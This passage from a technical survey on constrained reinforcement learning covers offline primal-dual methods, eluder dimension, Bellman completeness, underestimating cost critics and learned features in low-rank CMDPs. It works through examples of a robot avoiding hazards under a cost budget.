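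The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues would fail here. Both routes get the same estimated reward, estimated cost and bonus, so the softmax policy takes each route half the time. The average cost is 40, and the cost critic learns this average correctly. The multiplier rises towards its cap, here $2H/\zeta=80$, but it penalizes both routes equally, so the policy does not change. Net violation grows by 15 per episode, although a policy with equal reward and no cost exists. The junction has a reward range of 0 and a cost range of 80, so an agent that skipped states with a low reward range would skip the only decision that matters for safety.

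A separate cost network, as in standard deep safe RL, can learn its own features and avoid this particular failure if the robot's sensors distinguish the two routes.

### Offline learning without Bellman completeness

In offline constrained RL the algorithm has a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume exactly the condition above: the class $\mathcal F$ contains the reward and cost values of every policy in the policy class. They do not assume Bellman completeness. Their algorithm, PDCA, replaces regression on a backup with a test of average error. To find the cost critic of a policy $\pi$, it looks for a function $f$ in $\mathcal F$ that makes

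$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\Big|\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-c(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|$$

small, where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',\cdot)$ under $\pi$ and $\mathcal W$ is a set of weightings of the data. (The full objective has a further term, which compares $f$ on the policy's actions with $f$ on the actions in the data.) The true cost function $Q_c^\pi$ has zero average error at every state and action, so it passes the test under every weighting. The class has to contain that function, but the backups of other functions can lie outside it.

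Value realizability and good data coverage are not sufficient for efficient offline learning, by a lower bound of Foster and colleagues that Hong and colleagues cite, so an algorithm that doesn't assume completeness needs another assumption in its place. PDCA requires $\mathcal W$ to contain the importance weights of an optimal policy, which are the ratios of how often that policy visits each state-action pair to how often the pair occurs in the data.

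In each round, PDCA first updates the policy with a method such as natural policy gradient, then sets the multiplier to its best response. With on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal that approximately meets the budget. With a slightly stricter target, the policy meets the budget exactly, and the order of samples stays the same. If $\mathcal W$ lacks the optimal policy's weights, PDCA still does as well as the best policy whose weights $\mathcal W$ contains, but the sample bound rises to order $1/\varepsilon^4$.

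PDCA also requires the data to cover every policy in the class, including the unsafe ones. For the robot, the data must include plenty of driving through hazards, which designers who use offline data usually want to avoid.

### Spurious saddle points

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, need the data to cover only an optimal policy. They treat the visit frequencies $\mu(s,a)$ as a variable and look for a saddle point of

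$$\begin{aligned}L(\mu,\pi;Q,\lambda)={}&(1-\gamma)Q(s_0,\pi)+\mathbb E_\mu\big[r-\lambda c+\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a)\big]\\&+\lambda(1-\gamma)b,\end{aligned}$$

where $b$ is now the budget for discounted total cost. One player chooses $\mu$ and $\pi$ to maximize $L$, and the other chooses $Q$ and $\lambda$ to minimize it. The function $Q$ works as a consistency check. If $\mu$ does not match the visits that $\pi$ would make, some $Q$ exposes the mismatch and lowers $L$. When $Q$ has to come from a restricted class, the check has gaps, and a bad policy can form a saddle point that neither player can improve on within the classes. Ko and colleagues prove that such spurious saddle points can exist even when the classes contain an optimal policy, its visit frequencies, and the optimal values for every price on cost.

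A small example, ignoring discounting, shows how this can happen. At a junction, going left earns 10 with no cost and ends the episode. Going right leads to a second junction, where driving carefully earns 10 with no cost and driving carelessly earns 10 with a cost of 80. The budget is again 25. Let the class for $Q$ contain only the optimal values for each $\lambda$, and the class for $\mu$ only the visits of the safe policy that goes left. Driving carefully is optimal after going right for every $\lambda$, so every $Q$ in the class gives both directions a value of 10. Then $L=10+25\lambda$ whatever the policy does, and the minimizing player chooses $\lambda=0$. The policy that goes right and drives carelessly is therefore part of a saddle point, even though its cost is more than three times the budget.

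Slater's condition and a form of all-policy realizability together exclude these solutions. The realizability condition requires the class for $Q$ to contain, for every policy in the policy class, both its reward values and its reward values minus a fixed multiple of its cost values. The multiple is $1+1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, one more than the bound on the optimal multiplier. In the example, the second of these functions for the careless policy gives going right a value far below 10. The minimizing player can use it to lower $L$, so the saddle point disappears. The careless policy's own cost values rule it out, so the class has to represent the costs of policies that nobody would want to deploy.

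Ko and colleagues call this a strong condition and leave open whether a weaker one would do. In their experiments on eight simulated driving and running tasks, only their algorithm stayed within the cost limit on every task. It gave up reward to do so, with an average normalized score of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for BC-Safe, an imitation method that met the limit on average but not on every task. We can't tell from these scores whether the networks satisfied the realizability condition.

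### Large networks and the eluder dimension

Adding functions to a class never breaks realizability, as Ke and colleagues point out, so a large enough neural network is a reasonable way to meet all of these requirements. But enlarging the class increases another part of the bound. An optimistic proof has to limit how often new data can differ substantially from the agent's predictions. In the linear case, this limit holds because the bonuses shrink. For general classes, the usual measure is the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

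In the version that Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use, one fixes a true function $f^*$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and looks for the longest sequence of inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ such that for each $i$ some function $f_i$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\quad\text{and}\quad\big|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big|>\varepsilon.$$

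Each $f_i$ fits everything seen so far but is wrong about the next input. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all $f^*$ and all accuracies no finer than $\varepsilon$. Regret bounds for optimistic algorithms typically grow with the square root of the product of the eluder dimension, the log covering number and $K$. For linear functions of $d$ inputs with weights of norm at most $R$, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds the number of weights by only a logarithmic factor.

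The eluder dimension can be very large even for a single ReLU unit, which outputs $\max\{\langle\theta,x\rangle+\beta,0\}$ for weights $\theta$ and a bias $\beta$. Li and colleagues prove that it is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. The bias can be set so that the unit is zero on the whole unit ball except for a small cap around one direction. Exponentially many directions fit on the sphere with caps that don't overlap, so observing zero at some of them doesn't determine the value at the next. With 64 inputs and $\varepsilon=R/100$, the eluder dimension of this unit, which has 65 parameters, exceeds $10^{44}$. A regret or violation bound that contains such a number is vacuous for any feasible run.

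The eluder dimension only gives upper bounds, and Li and colleagues mention cases where it is too pessimistic. ReLU units, however, are hard for any algorithm. In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved that the eluder dimension is exponential, and also showed that any algorithm needs order $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ samples to find the best action when the reward is an unknown ReLU unit. They found a separate problem with optimism. If the true reward is linear but the class is a two-layer network of width $d$, the standard optimistic algorithm still takes exponentially long, because it keeps trying actions where some network consistent with the data has a spike. A cost can also have a spike, for example when a hazard matters only in a narrow range of lidar readings, and safe driving elsewhere does not reveal it.

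These are worst cases over every function a network could represent, and gradient training may never produce most of those functions. This is a reasonable explanation of why deep RL works at all, but it does not give a bound. There have been several attempts to prove a result that avoids the exponential.

Dong and colleagues target local maxima instead of the global optimum. For deterministic rewards and transitions, their algorithm has sublinear regret relative to approximate local maxima, at a rate that depends on how well the function class can be learned from a sequence of examples. This guarantee does not carry over directly to a constrained problem, because the proof in the previous section compares the agent with the best safe policy, and a local maximum of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost may be worse than that policy.

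*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) keeps the global optimum and counts only functions close to the true one. It studies generalized linear models, which apply a fixed curve such as the logistic function to a linear score. Their ordinary eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the size $S$ of the weights, although the exponent in the paper's logistic lower bound is only about $S/4300$. The localized version is of order $d$, up to logarithms, and the exponential factor $e^S$ then appears only in a term that barely grows with the length of the run. The result extends to reinforcement learning with a finite horizon, but these models are far simpler than deep networks. The paper also treats cost as the quantity to minimize, not as a constraint.

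*Coverability* is a property of the environment rather than the function class. It is small when a single distribution over states and actions covers the visits of every policy reasonably well. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that small coverability is enough for regret of order $\sqrt K$, up to other factors. This bound can be exponentially better than the one from the Bellman-eluder dimension, a variant of the eluder dimension for Bellman errors. Coverability suits neural networks better because a larger network does not change it and affects the regret bound only through the network's log covering number. But the algorithm in that analysis, GOLF, needs Bellman completeness, which a larger network does not guarantee.

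## Bellman completeness: why small Bellman error does not mean correct costs

A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, but it may still lose Bellman completeness. For a policy $\pi$, the backup of a cost critic $f$ in the discounted setting that deep RL mostly uses is

$$(\mathcal T^\pi_c f)(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s',\pi)\big].$$

The true cost function $Q_c^\pi$ is the only bounded function that this backup leaves unchanged. A complete class $\mathcal F$ contains the backups of all its functions, and the usual measure of how far a class falls short is its *inherent Bellman error*,

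$$\mathcal I=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\;\big\|g-\mathcal T^\pi_c f\big\|,$$

where the norm is a root mean square over the data. For each $f$ the infimum finds the best fit to its backup, and the supremum picks the $f$ whose backup is hardest to fit. A complete class has $\mathcal I=0$. Completeness is the stronger requirement, since repeated backups converge to $Q_c^\pi$ and a complete class that contains its own limits must therefore contain it.

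### Adding a function can destroy completeness

A class containing only the robot's true cost function is complete, because the Bellman backup of that function is the function itself. Adding the zero function, as in the earlier example, makes the class incomplete, because the backup of zero is the cost of the present step, which the class lacks. Adding that one-step cost still leaves the class incomplete, because its backup is the cost over two steps, and so on. Each added function is closer to the true cost function, but in general the class never becomes complete.

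Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, contrasts completeness with ordinary regression, where enlarging a function class that is too small should reduce the approximation error. For completeness, the class must also represent the Bellman backup of each function added. A wider cost network can therefore have a smaller error on $Q_c^\pi$ but a larger inherent Bellman error.

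A primal-dual method needs completeness for more than one policy, because it evaluates a new policy each time $\lambda$ changes. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that requiring a linear class to be closed under the backup of every policy is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP, provided every state has two distinct feature vectors. This is because, if two policies differ only in state $x$, their backups of the same function differ by the probability of moving to $x$ times a constant. Both backups are linear in the features, so the probability must be linear too. Closure under a smaller set of policies may require less.

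### Two states, no cost, and a critic that diverges

The standard example of what goes wrong follows a counter-example in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). It has two states and one action. Both states lead to the second state, and every cost is zero. The critic has a single weight $w$ and gives the first state the value $w$ and the second $2w$. The true values are zero, so the class is realizable with $w=0$.

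Fitted iteration starts from some $w$, computes the backup and refits. Since both states lead to the second, the backup is $2\gamma w$ in each. The class cannot represent two equal values other than zero, so least squares has to compromise. With the two states equally common in the data, the new weight minimizes

$$(w_{\text{new}}-2\gamma w)^2+(2w_{\text{new}}-2\gamma w)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w_{\text{new}}=6\gamma w$, or $w_{\text{new}}=\tfrac65\gamma w$. The estimate grows whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it grows by a factor of 1.188 per round, or about 31-fold in 20 rounds. This example has no noise, and more data would not change the result.

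Episodic algorithms such as the one by Ghosh and colleagues run one regression per step, backwards from the end, so they start from a correct value of zero. But in this example they would multiply any regression error by $6/5$ at each step. An error of 0.01 in $w$ would become 0.38 twenty steps earlier and about 90 fifty steps earlier. The linear CMDP assumption excludes this example. Because the two states have features 1 and 2, a linear model would have to make the second state twice as likely as the first to move to any given state, but both move to the same state with probability 1.

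### What the divergence does to λ

Off-policy methods such as SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag update the multiplier using the learned cost critic, averaged over states from a buffer of past experience, as *SGPC* describes. Suppose the robot stays in the second state, the critic starts at $w=1$, the budget is 25, and $\lambda$ starts at zero and is updated once per round with a step size of 0.035. The estimated cost $2w$ is below the budget for the first 14 rounds, so $\lambda$ stays at zero. The estimate reaches 26.5 in round 15 and 63 in round 20, when $\lambda$ is about 3.7, although the robot has never incurred any cost. In a larger problem containing these two states, the policy would now give up reward to avoid a nonexistent cost.

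Clipping the critic at 100, the largest possible discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$, stops its estimate from growing but does not correct it. The estimate stays at 100, and $\lambda$ rises by about 2.6 per round until it reaches its cap.

Starting at $w=-1$ is more dangerous. After 20 rounds, the critic estimates the second state's cost as $-63$. If this state makes up half of the batch and the critic correctly estimates a cost of 80 for each state in the other half, the average estimate is under 9. $\lambda$ then falls, although the true average is 40. Clipping at zero, as Ghosh and colleagues do, would prevent this case. Updating $\lambda$ from measured episode costs would keep the critic's error out of $\lambda$ in both cases, but the policy would still choose actions using a wrong critic.

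### Theorems that need completeness, and what the others pay

Hong and colleagues knew of only one earlier algorithm for offline constrained RL that uses function approximation and is provably sample-efficient, published by Le, Voloshin and Yue in 2019. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the algorithm uses fitted Q iteration to find a policy for the current $\lambda$ and a no-regret online method to update $\lambda$. Fitted Q iteration repeats the same backup-and-refit step that diverges above, so the theorem requires the class to be closed under the backup of every candidate policy. It also requires the data to cover every sequence of such policies, including sequences that switch policy at each step. Under these assumptions, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. PDCA, the algorithm of Hong and colleagues, achieves the same rate without completeness,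 but it requires a class that contains the importance weights of an optimal policy.

Zanette keeps the value class as it is and asks how much completeness it lacks near the truth. The inherent Bellman error takes the worst function in the class, however absurd, but the function that matters is the one the algorithm returns. Zanette therefore compares the part of the backup that the class misses with the whole Bellman error, function by function:

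$$\kappa=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\|g-\mathcal T^\pi f\|}{\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|}.$$

This ratio is 0 for a complete class and never exceeds 1, because $g=f$ is always available. If $Q^\pi$ is in the class, the error in the estimated value of a policy after $n$ samples is then, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

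Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the squared Bellman error can grow between the data and the states the policy visits, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Earlier bounds lacked the factor $1/(1-\kappa)$ but had an error floor of $\sqrt C\,\mathcal I/(1-\gamma)$ that more data did not lower. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=4$ and an inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ of 0.1 per step, that floor is 20, or 80% of a budget of 25. Zanette's bound has no floor, and at $\kappa=0.7$ it is about three times the bound for a complete class.

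The bound holds for the minimizer of a particular loss, $\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\|g-\mathcal T^\pi f\|^2$. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.99$, this loss is about $0.088w^2$, so its minimizer is the correct $w=0$. Here $\kappa$ is about 0.90, so the bound is ten times as large as with a complete class, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as much data. Fitted iteration diverges on the same data, and Zanette's guarantee covers it only if it converges. Nobody has shown that there is always an efficient way to minimize the loss. At $\gamma=5/6$, $w_{\text{new}}=w$ for every $w$, so the loss is zero everywhere, $\kappa=1$, and minimizing the loss no longer identifies the correct $w$.

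Another weakness of the example is that its data do not match the policy. A robot following the policy spends almost all its time in the second state, but the regression weights the two states equally. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) traces the divergence to this mismatch. A backup shrinks errors averaged over the states the policy visits, but not necessarily errors averaged over a different distribution. The paper's method weights each regression by the ratio of the policy's distribution to the data's and leaves the rest of fitted iteration unchanged. With a uniformly random start and $\gamma=0.99$, the weights in the example become 0.005 and 0.995, and the growth factor falls from 1.188 to 0.991, so the estimate slowly shrinks towards zero.

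However, the algorithm has to learn the ratios from data that cover the policy's visits, and errors in the ratios matter more where the class is further from complete. Learned weights were tested on a version of CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. They reduced the average error in a policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and lowered the error on 44 of the datasets. This gain is modest compared with the finite-state examples, where van der Laan and Kallus could compute the weights exactly. Their proof also requires a convex function class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

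### Low Bellman error with wrong values

An engineer who trains a cost network can't compute $\mathcal I$ or $\kappa$, but can watch the critic's loss, which is built from the Bellman error $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a poor guide to the value error $\Delta=f-Q^\pi$. The two are related by

$$f(s,a)-(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta(s',a')\big],$$

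so errors with the same sign at successive states mostly cancel. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost critic that is 20 too low everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.2 per step. It would put a policy with a true cost of 40 comfortably inside a budget of 25. A critic whose errors are 0.2 in random directions has a Bellman error of about the same size and is nearly perfect. In general, when both averages run over the policy's own visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average Bellman error.

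With incomplete data, even zero Bellman error does not guarantee correct costs. Suppose the data contain a cost-free step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but no steps from $s_1$, where the policy would drive through hazards forever. A critic that gives both states a cost of zero satisfies the Bellman equation on all the data, although the true costs are 99 for $s_0$ and 100 for $s_1$.

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested neural networks on five simulated locomotion tasks. They evaluated a fully trained policy, using data collected with that policy and with increasingly noisy versions of it. The noise level sets both the probability of a random action and the size of the random disturbance added to the other actions. Because the simulator and the policy are deterministic, they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They compared Bellman residual minimization (BRM), which minimizes the Bellman error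 directly, with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which regresses on a frozen copy of the critic as deep safe RL does. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the absolute value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task and data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
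| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid with the noisiest data, BRM's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than FQE's, but its value error was six times larger. FQE had the lower value error on every off-policy dataset in the study. FQE's training loss was no better than Bellman error at indicating accuracy. This is partly because the training target changes as the network learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that computing the target from a frozen copy of the network slows this drift without removing it, so the same loss can correspond to different levels of accuracy at different points in a run.

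When the data came from the policy itself, however, Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error among critics trained by the same method. A falling loss in on-policy training is therefore some evidence that the critic is improving, though it doesn't guarantee that the cost is under budget. The experiments covered only reward critics, but the identity above also holds for costs.

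The BRM networks reached very low Bellman errors, so they were flexible enough to nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. But the functions they learned were wrong, because the data were missing transitions and the objective let the network adjust both sides of the equation. A low Bellman error for one function doesn't test completeness, which concerns the backups of every function in the class, so the experiment doesn't show whether completeness held.

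### Cost critics that underestimate

A reward critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks actions correctly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes this point to explain why errors in the cost critic are worse. The cost budget is an absolute number, so a cost critic that underestimates by 20 everywhere can make an unsafe policy look safe.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the cost critic's errors to be underestimates. When a policy is over budget, the algorithm moves it towards actions with low estimated cost, including actions whose cost the critic has underestimated by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 30, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 20 three times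 out of four and 40 otherwise, so it averages 25. If the budget is 25, a policy that picks the action with the lower estimate appears, on average, to meet it, although its true cost is 30. The Bellman backup then passes the low estimate on to earlier states.

To check this, they compared the cost critics of two deep safe RL methods with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The methods were CPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adds control terms to the update of $\lambda$. Both critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training, across several environments. This comparison is more informative than a training loss because it measures value error against actual outcomes, but it can't identify the cause. Noise, a policy that has changed since the critic was last updated, gaps in the data,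 and a function class that is not Bellman complete could all make the estimates too low.

Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost in states that resemble recent unsafe ones and adjusts its size based on the measured bias. In their tests, the bias came close to zero and constraint violations fell. Adding a constant to the cost was not an adequate substitute, since a constant of 5 produced more frequent violations than a constant of 3. Their proof that the corrected critic converges assumes that values are stored in a table and that every state and action is visited infinitely often, so it does not cover the networks they trained.

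The optimism bonus of Ghosh and colleagues also lowers the cost critic's estimates, but by a known amount that shrinks as data accumulate, and the violation bound accounts for it. The bias that Gao and colleagues measured is not known in advance and need not shrink with more data.

Other recent methods push the estimates upwards:

- *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which leaves fewer policies that count as safe.
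- *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to give unsafe and unfamiliar actions an average cost above a set threshold.
- *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and builds each target from the higher of two drawn at random.

Disagreement between critics helps detect errors from noise, because separately initialized networks make different random errors, but it is much less useful for detecting errors from incompleteness. In the two-state example, four critics that started from similar positive weights would all diverge while still agreeing closely with one another.

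*SGPC* instead corrects the critic with data, subtracting the difference between the critic's average estimate and the average cost measured in recent episodes. This assumes that the critic is wrong by about the same amount everywhere. *SGPC* presents the correction as a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different remaining times. A Bellman loss is least sensitive to a uniform error, so measured costs add information that the loss can't supply.

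### Measuring completeness itself

None of these experiments on neural networks measures completeness. Gao and colleagues measure value error, and Fujimoto and colleagues measure both value error and Bellman error. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* comes closest by reporting the size of Bellman residuals on unfamiliar trajectories, but residuals can cancel, as described above. Loss of feature rank and loss of plasticity (the capacity to fit new targets) are also symptoms of incompleteness. Late in training, a network with either problem may be unable to fit a backup that a fresh network of the same size could fit.

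In a simulator, one could test completeness directly by saving the cost critic at intervals during training, estimating each saved critic's backup from many next states sampled from the same state and action, and training a fresh network of the same size to match that backup. The repeated sampling is necessary because transitions are random, and it isn't possible on a real robot. The remaining error on held-out states estimates how much of the backup the class misses, though a large error could also come from the optimizer. The test covers only the critics that appeared in that run, so a small error would not establish that $\mathcal I$ is small. It would show that completeness nearly held for the functions the algorithm used, which is closer to what the violation depends on.

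## Known cost features and what it takes to learn them

In a linear CMDP, Bellman completeness comes with the feature map $\phi$. The difficulty is then to obtain such a map. Papers often deal with it by calling the cost side of the problem "known", a word that can stand for three separate assumptions:

- the algorithm receives the feature map $\phi$;
- the algorithm can look up the cost $c(s,a)$ of any state and action, including ones it has never tried;
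- the cost is linear in the same features that describe the transitions.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is given and that the cost is linear in it, but their algorithm learns the cost weights from observed costs. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* makes the same two assumptions and also assumes that the weights are known, with a footnote that the results extend to unknown weights. In *Double Duality*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use one feature map for the cost and another for the transitions. The designer supplies the cost features, and the algorithm has to find the transition features in a finite set of candidates.

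If the cost $c$ is known, it doesn't need to be linear in the same features as the transitions. The designer can append $c$ to $\phi$ as one more coordinate and give it zero weight in the transitions, which makes both the transitions and the cost linear in $d+1$ features. This is why *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) can allow costs of any shape even though the transition features are unknown. Both papers' algorithms plan in a learned model of the environment and evaluate the cost there.

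| Work | Transition features | Cost function | Cost linear in transition features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Given | Learned from observed costs | Assumed |
| *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* | Given | Given | Assumed |
| Li and colleagues | Learned | Given through its own features | Not needed |
| Huang and colleagues | Learned | Given | Not needed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned | Needed for planning | Not needed |
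| Liu and colleagues | Learned | Observed, but needed in the feature search | Assumed |

### When a hazard cost is not linear in the features

Suppose the robot drives along a line from 0 to 1 with the goal at 1, and its reward increases linearly with its position $x$. The features $(1,x)$ predict this reward exactly. A hazard covers the middle 5% of the line, so the cost is 1 for $x$ between 0.475 and 0.525, and 0 elsewhere.

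If the data cover the line evenly, the best linear fit to the cost is 0.05 at every position. The hazard is symmetric about the middle, so a sloped fit does no better. Over 1,000 steps, every policy has a fitted cost of 50, whether the robot parks at the goal or in the hazard. Every policy therefore appears to exceed the budget of 25, and the multiplier penalizes them all equally. The mean squared error is only 0.0475, which looks small because most positions have a cost of zero.

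Features that describe the transitions exactly do better. If the environment charges the cost on arrival in a hazard, the expected cost of an action is the probability of landing there, and in a linear CMDP this is

$$c(s,a)=\mathbb P(s'\in\text{hazard}\mid s,a)=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\int_{\text{hazard}}d\mu\Big\rangle.$$

The cost is automatically linear in $\phi$, however small the hazard is. But the features have to predict the next state completely, and for a robot with nearly deterministic motion this takes a very large $d$.

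Costs that depend on the action itself are a harder case. Suppose the robot also incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it sounds its horn. The horn doesn't change where the robot goes, so the smallest map that describes the transitions gives the same vector to driving with and without the horn, and no weights can give the two different costs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes costs unrelated to the transition structure.

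### Learning the features, step by step

A low-rank CMDP is a linear CMDP in which the algorithm does not receive $\phi$. Liu and colleagues give it a finite class $\Phi$ of candidate maps instead, one of which must be the true $\phi^*$. Each round of their algorithm, MFRLC, has four steps:

1. For every step $h$ of the episode, the algorithm twice follows the previous round's policy up to step $h$ and then takes a uniformly random action. It stores the two resulting transitions in separate buffers.
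2. It uses the buffers to choose a feature map $\hat\phi_k$ from the candidates.
3. It recomputes the features of all past data under $\hat\phi_k$ and applies the regression, bonus and softmax of Ghosh and colleagues.
4. It runs the resulting policy for one episode and updates $\lambda$ from the estimated cost.

The choice of features in step 2 aims at

$$\min_{\phi\in\Phi_h}\;\max_{v\in\mathcal V_h}\;\min_{w}\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle-\mathbb E[v(s')]\big)^2\Big],$$

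where $\mathcal V_h$ is a set of test functions of the next state. A map does well if the expected next value of every test function is nearly linear in it. This is approximate Bellman completeness, restricted to the functions the proof needs. The search alternates between finding the test function that the current map predicts worst and finding a map that predicts all the test functions found so far. It stops when the worst error falls below a threshold of order $d^2/\sqrt k$.

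The algorithm observes samples of $v(s')$, not its expectation, so the squared loss also contains noise. If $v(s')$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, even the true features have a loss of 0.25. A search for the largest loss would favour noisy test functions over badly predicted ones. MFRLC therefore estimates the noise as the lowest loss that any candidate achieves on the second buffer, and subtracts it.

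Some of the test functions take a maximum over actions of an expression containing reward plus utility, which equals reward minus cost up to a constant. Evaluating them at a sampled next state requires this sum for every action, including those the agent did not take. As written, the feature search therefore needs to look up the sum for unobserved actions, even though the regression in step 3 uses only observed costs.

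Enlarging the candidate class mainly increases computation. The bound depends on the class size only through the fourth root of a logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by at most 19%. But each search for the worst test function requires two ridge regressions for every pair of a candidate and a test function, or two million regressions with a thousand of each.

### What the exponent 3/4 costs

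The regret and the net violation of MFRLC are both at most of order

$$\frac{H^3d^2|\mathcal A|^{3/2}K^{3/4}}{\zeta},$$

up to logarithms. The factor $|\mathcal A|^{3/2}$ comes from the uniformly random actions. The exponent $3/4$ comes from the feature search, whose mean squared prediction error after $k$ rounds is of order $d^2/\sqrt k$. The proof multiplies this error by the $k$ data points and takes the square root, which gives $d\,k^{1/4}$. It then multiplies by the uncertainty that remains in the features, which sums to order $\sqrt{dK}$ over the run. The product grows like $K^{3/4}$. With known features, the first factor has no power of $k$ and the result is $\sqrt K$.

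The bound on the average violation therefore falls like $K^{-1/4}$ instead of $K^{-1/2}$. One experiment by Liu and colleagues used 64 features, three actions, eight steps and a margin of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for that problem falls below the trivial one after about $3\times10^{24}$ episodes, but the experiment ran for only 15,552. They do not claim that it confirms the rate.

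Liu and colleagues leave open whether $\sqrt K$ is possible with unknown features, but two results suggest that it is, at least for algorithms that also model the transitions. Li and colleagues had already proved bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on regret and violation in 2024, with given cost features. Their result also narrows Liu and colleagues' claim to have the first sublinear bounds with unknown features. Zhou and colleagues also prove bounds of order $\sqrt K$. They fit the transitions by maximum likelihood, and the squared error of this fit falls like $1/k$, so the factor $k^{1/4}$ disappears. However, their candidate class must contain the true law of the transitions, while MFRLC needs only the true features.

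### Exploration outside the violation count

The regret and violation of MFRLC include only the episode in step 4. Step 1 runs two partial episodes for each time step $h$, so each round has $2H$ uncounted trajectories and one counted trajectory. For the robot with $H=1{,}000$, that is 2,000 uncounted trajectories per round.

Suppose the previous policy spends exactly 25 steps in hazards, spread evenly over the episode. The 2,000 partial episodes then include about 25,000 hazard steps, but the violation sum includes only the 25 from the full episode. Most of the uncounted steps are no worse than normal driving, since they come from a policy that meets the budget. The random action at the end of each partial episode is more worrying. If one in a hundred of these actions caused a collision, there would be 20 collisions per round, and the net violation in the theorem could still be zero. The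 number of random actions per round also stays the same throughout training.

In a simulator, learning the features takes only computation. On a physical robot, it can also cause harm, which the theorem does not cover because it bounds only the harm done by the policies the algorithm chooses to deploy.

Zhou and colleagues note that exploration can cause real collisions even when the final policy is safe. Their $\sqrt K$ bound covers the policies the algorithm returns, while the data come from uniformly random actions. They also bound the violation of a policy that mixes in random actions with probability $k^{-p}$ in round $k$. Increasing $p$ reduces exploration, which makes the features worse and raises the first bound to order $K^{1/2+p}$, while the random actions add order $K^{1-p}$. The two terms are equal at $p=1/4$, which gives $K^{3/4}$. The exponent is the same as for MFRLC, but this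 bound includes the violation from exploration.

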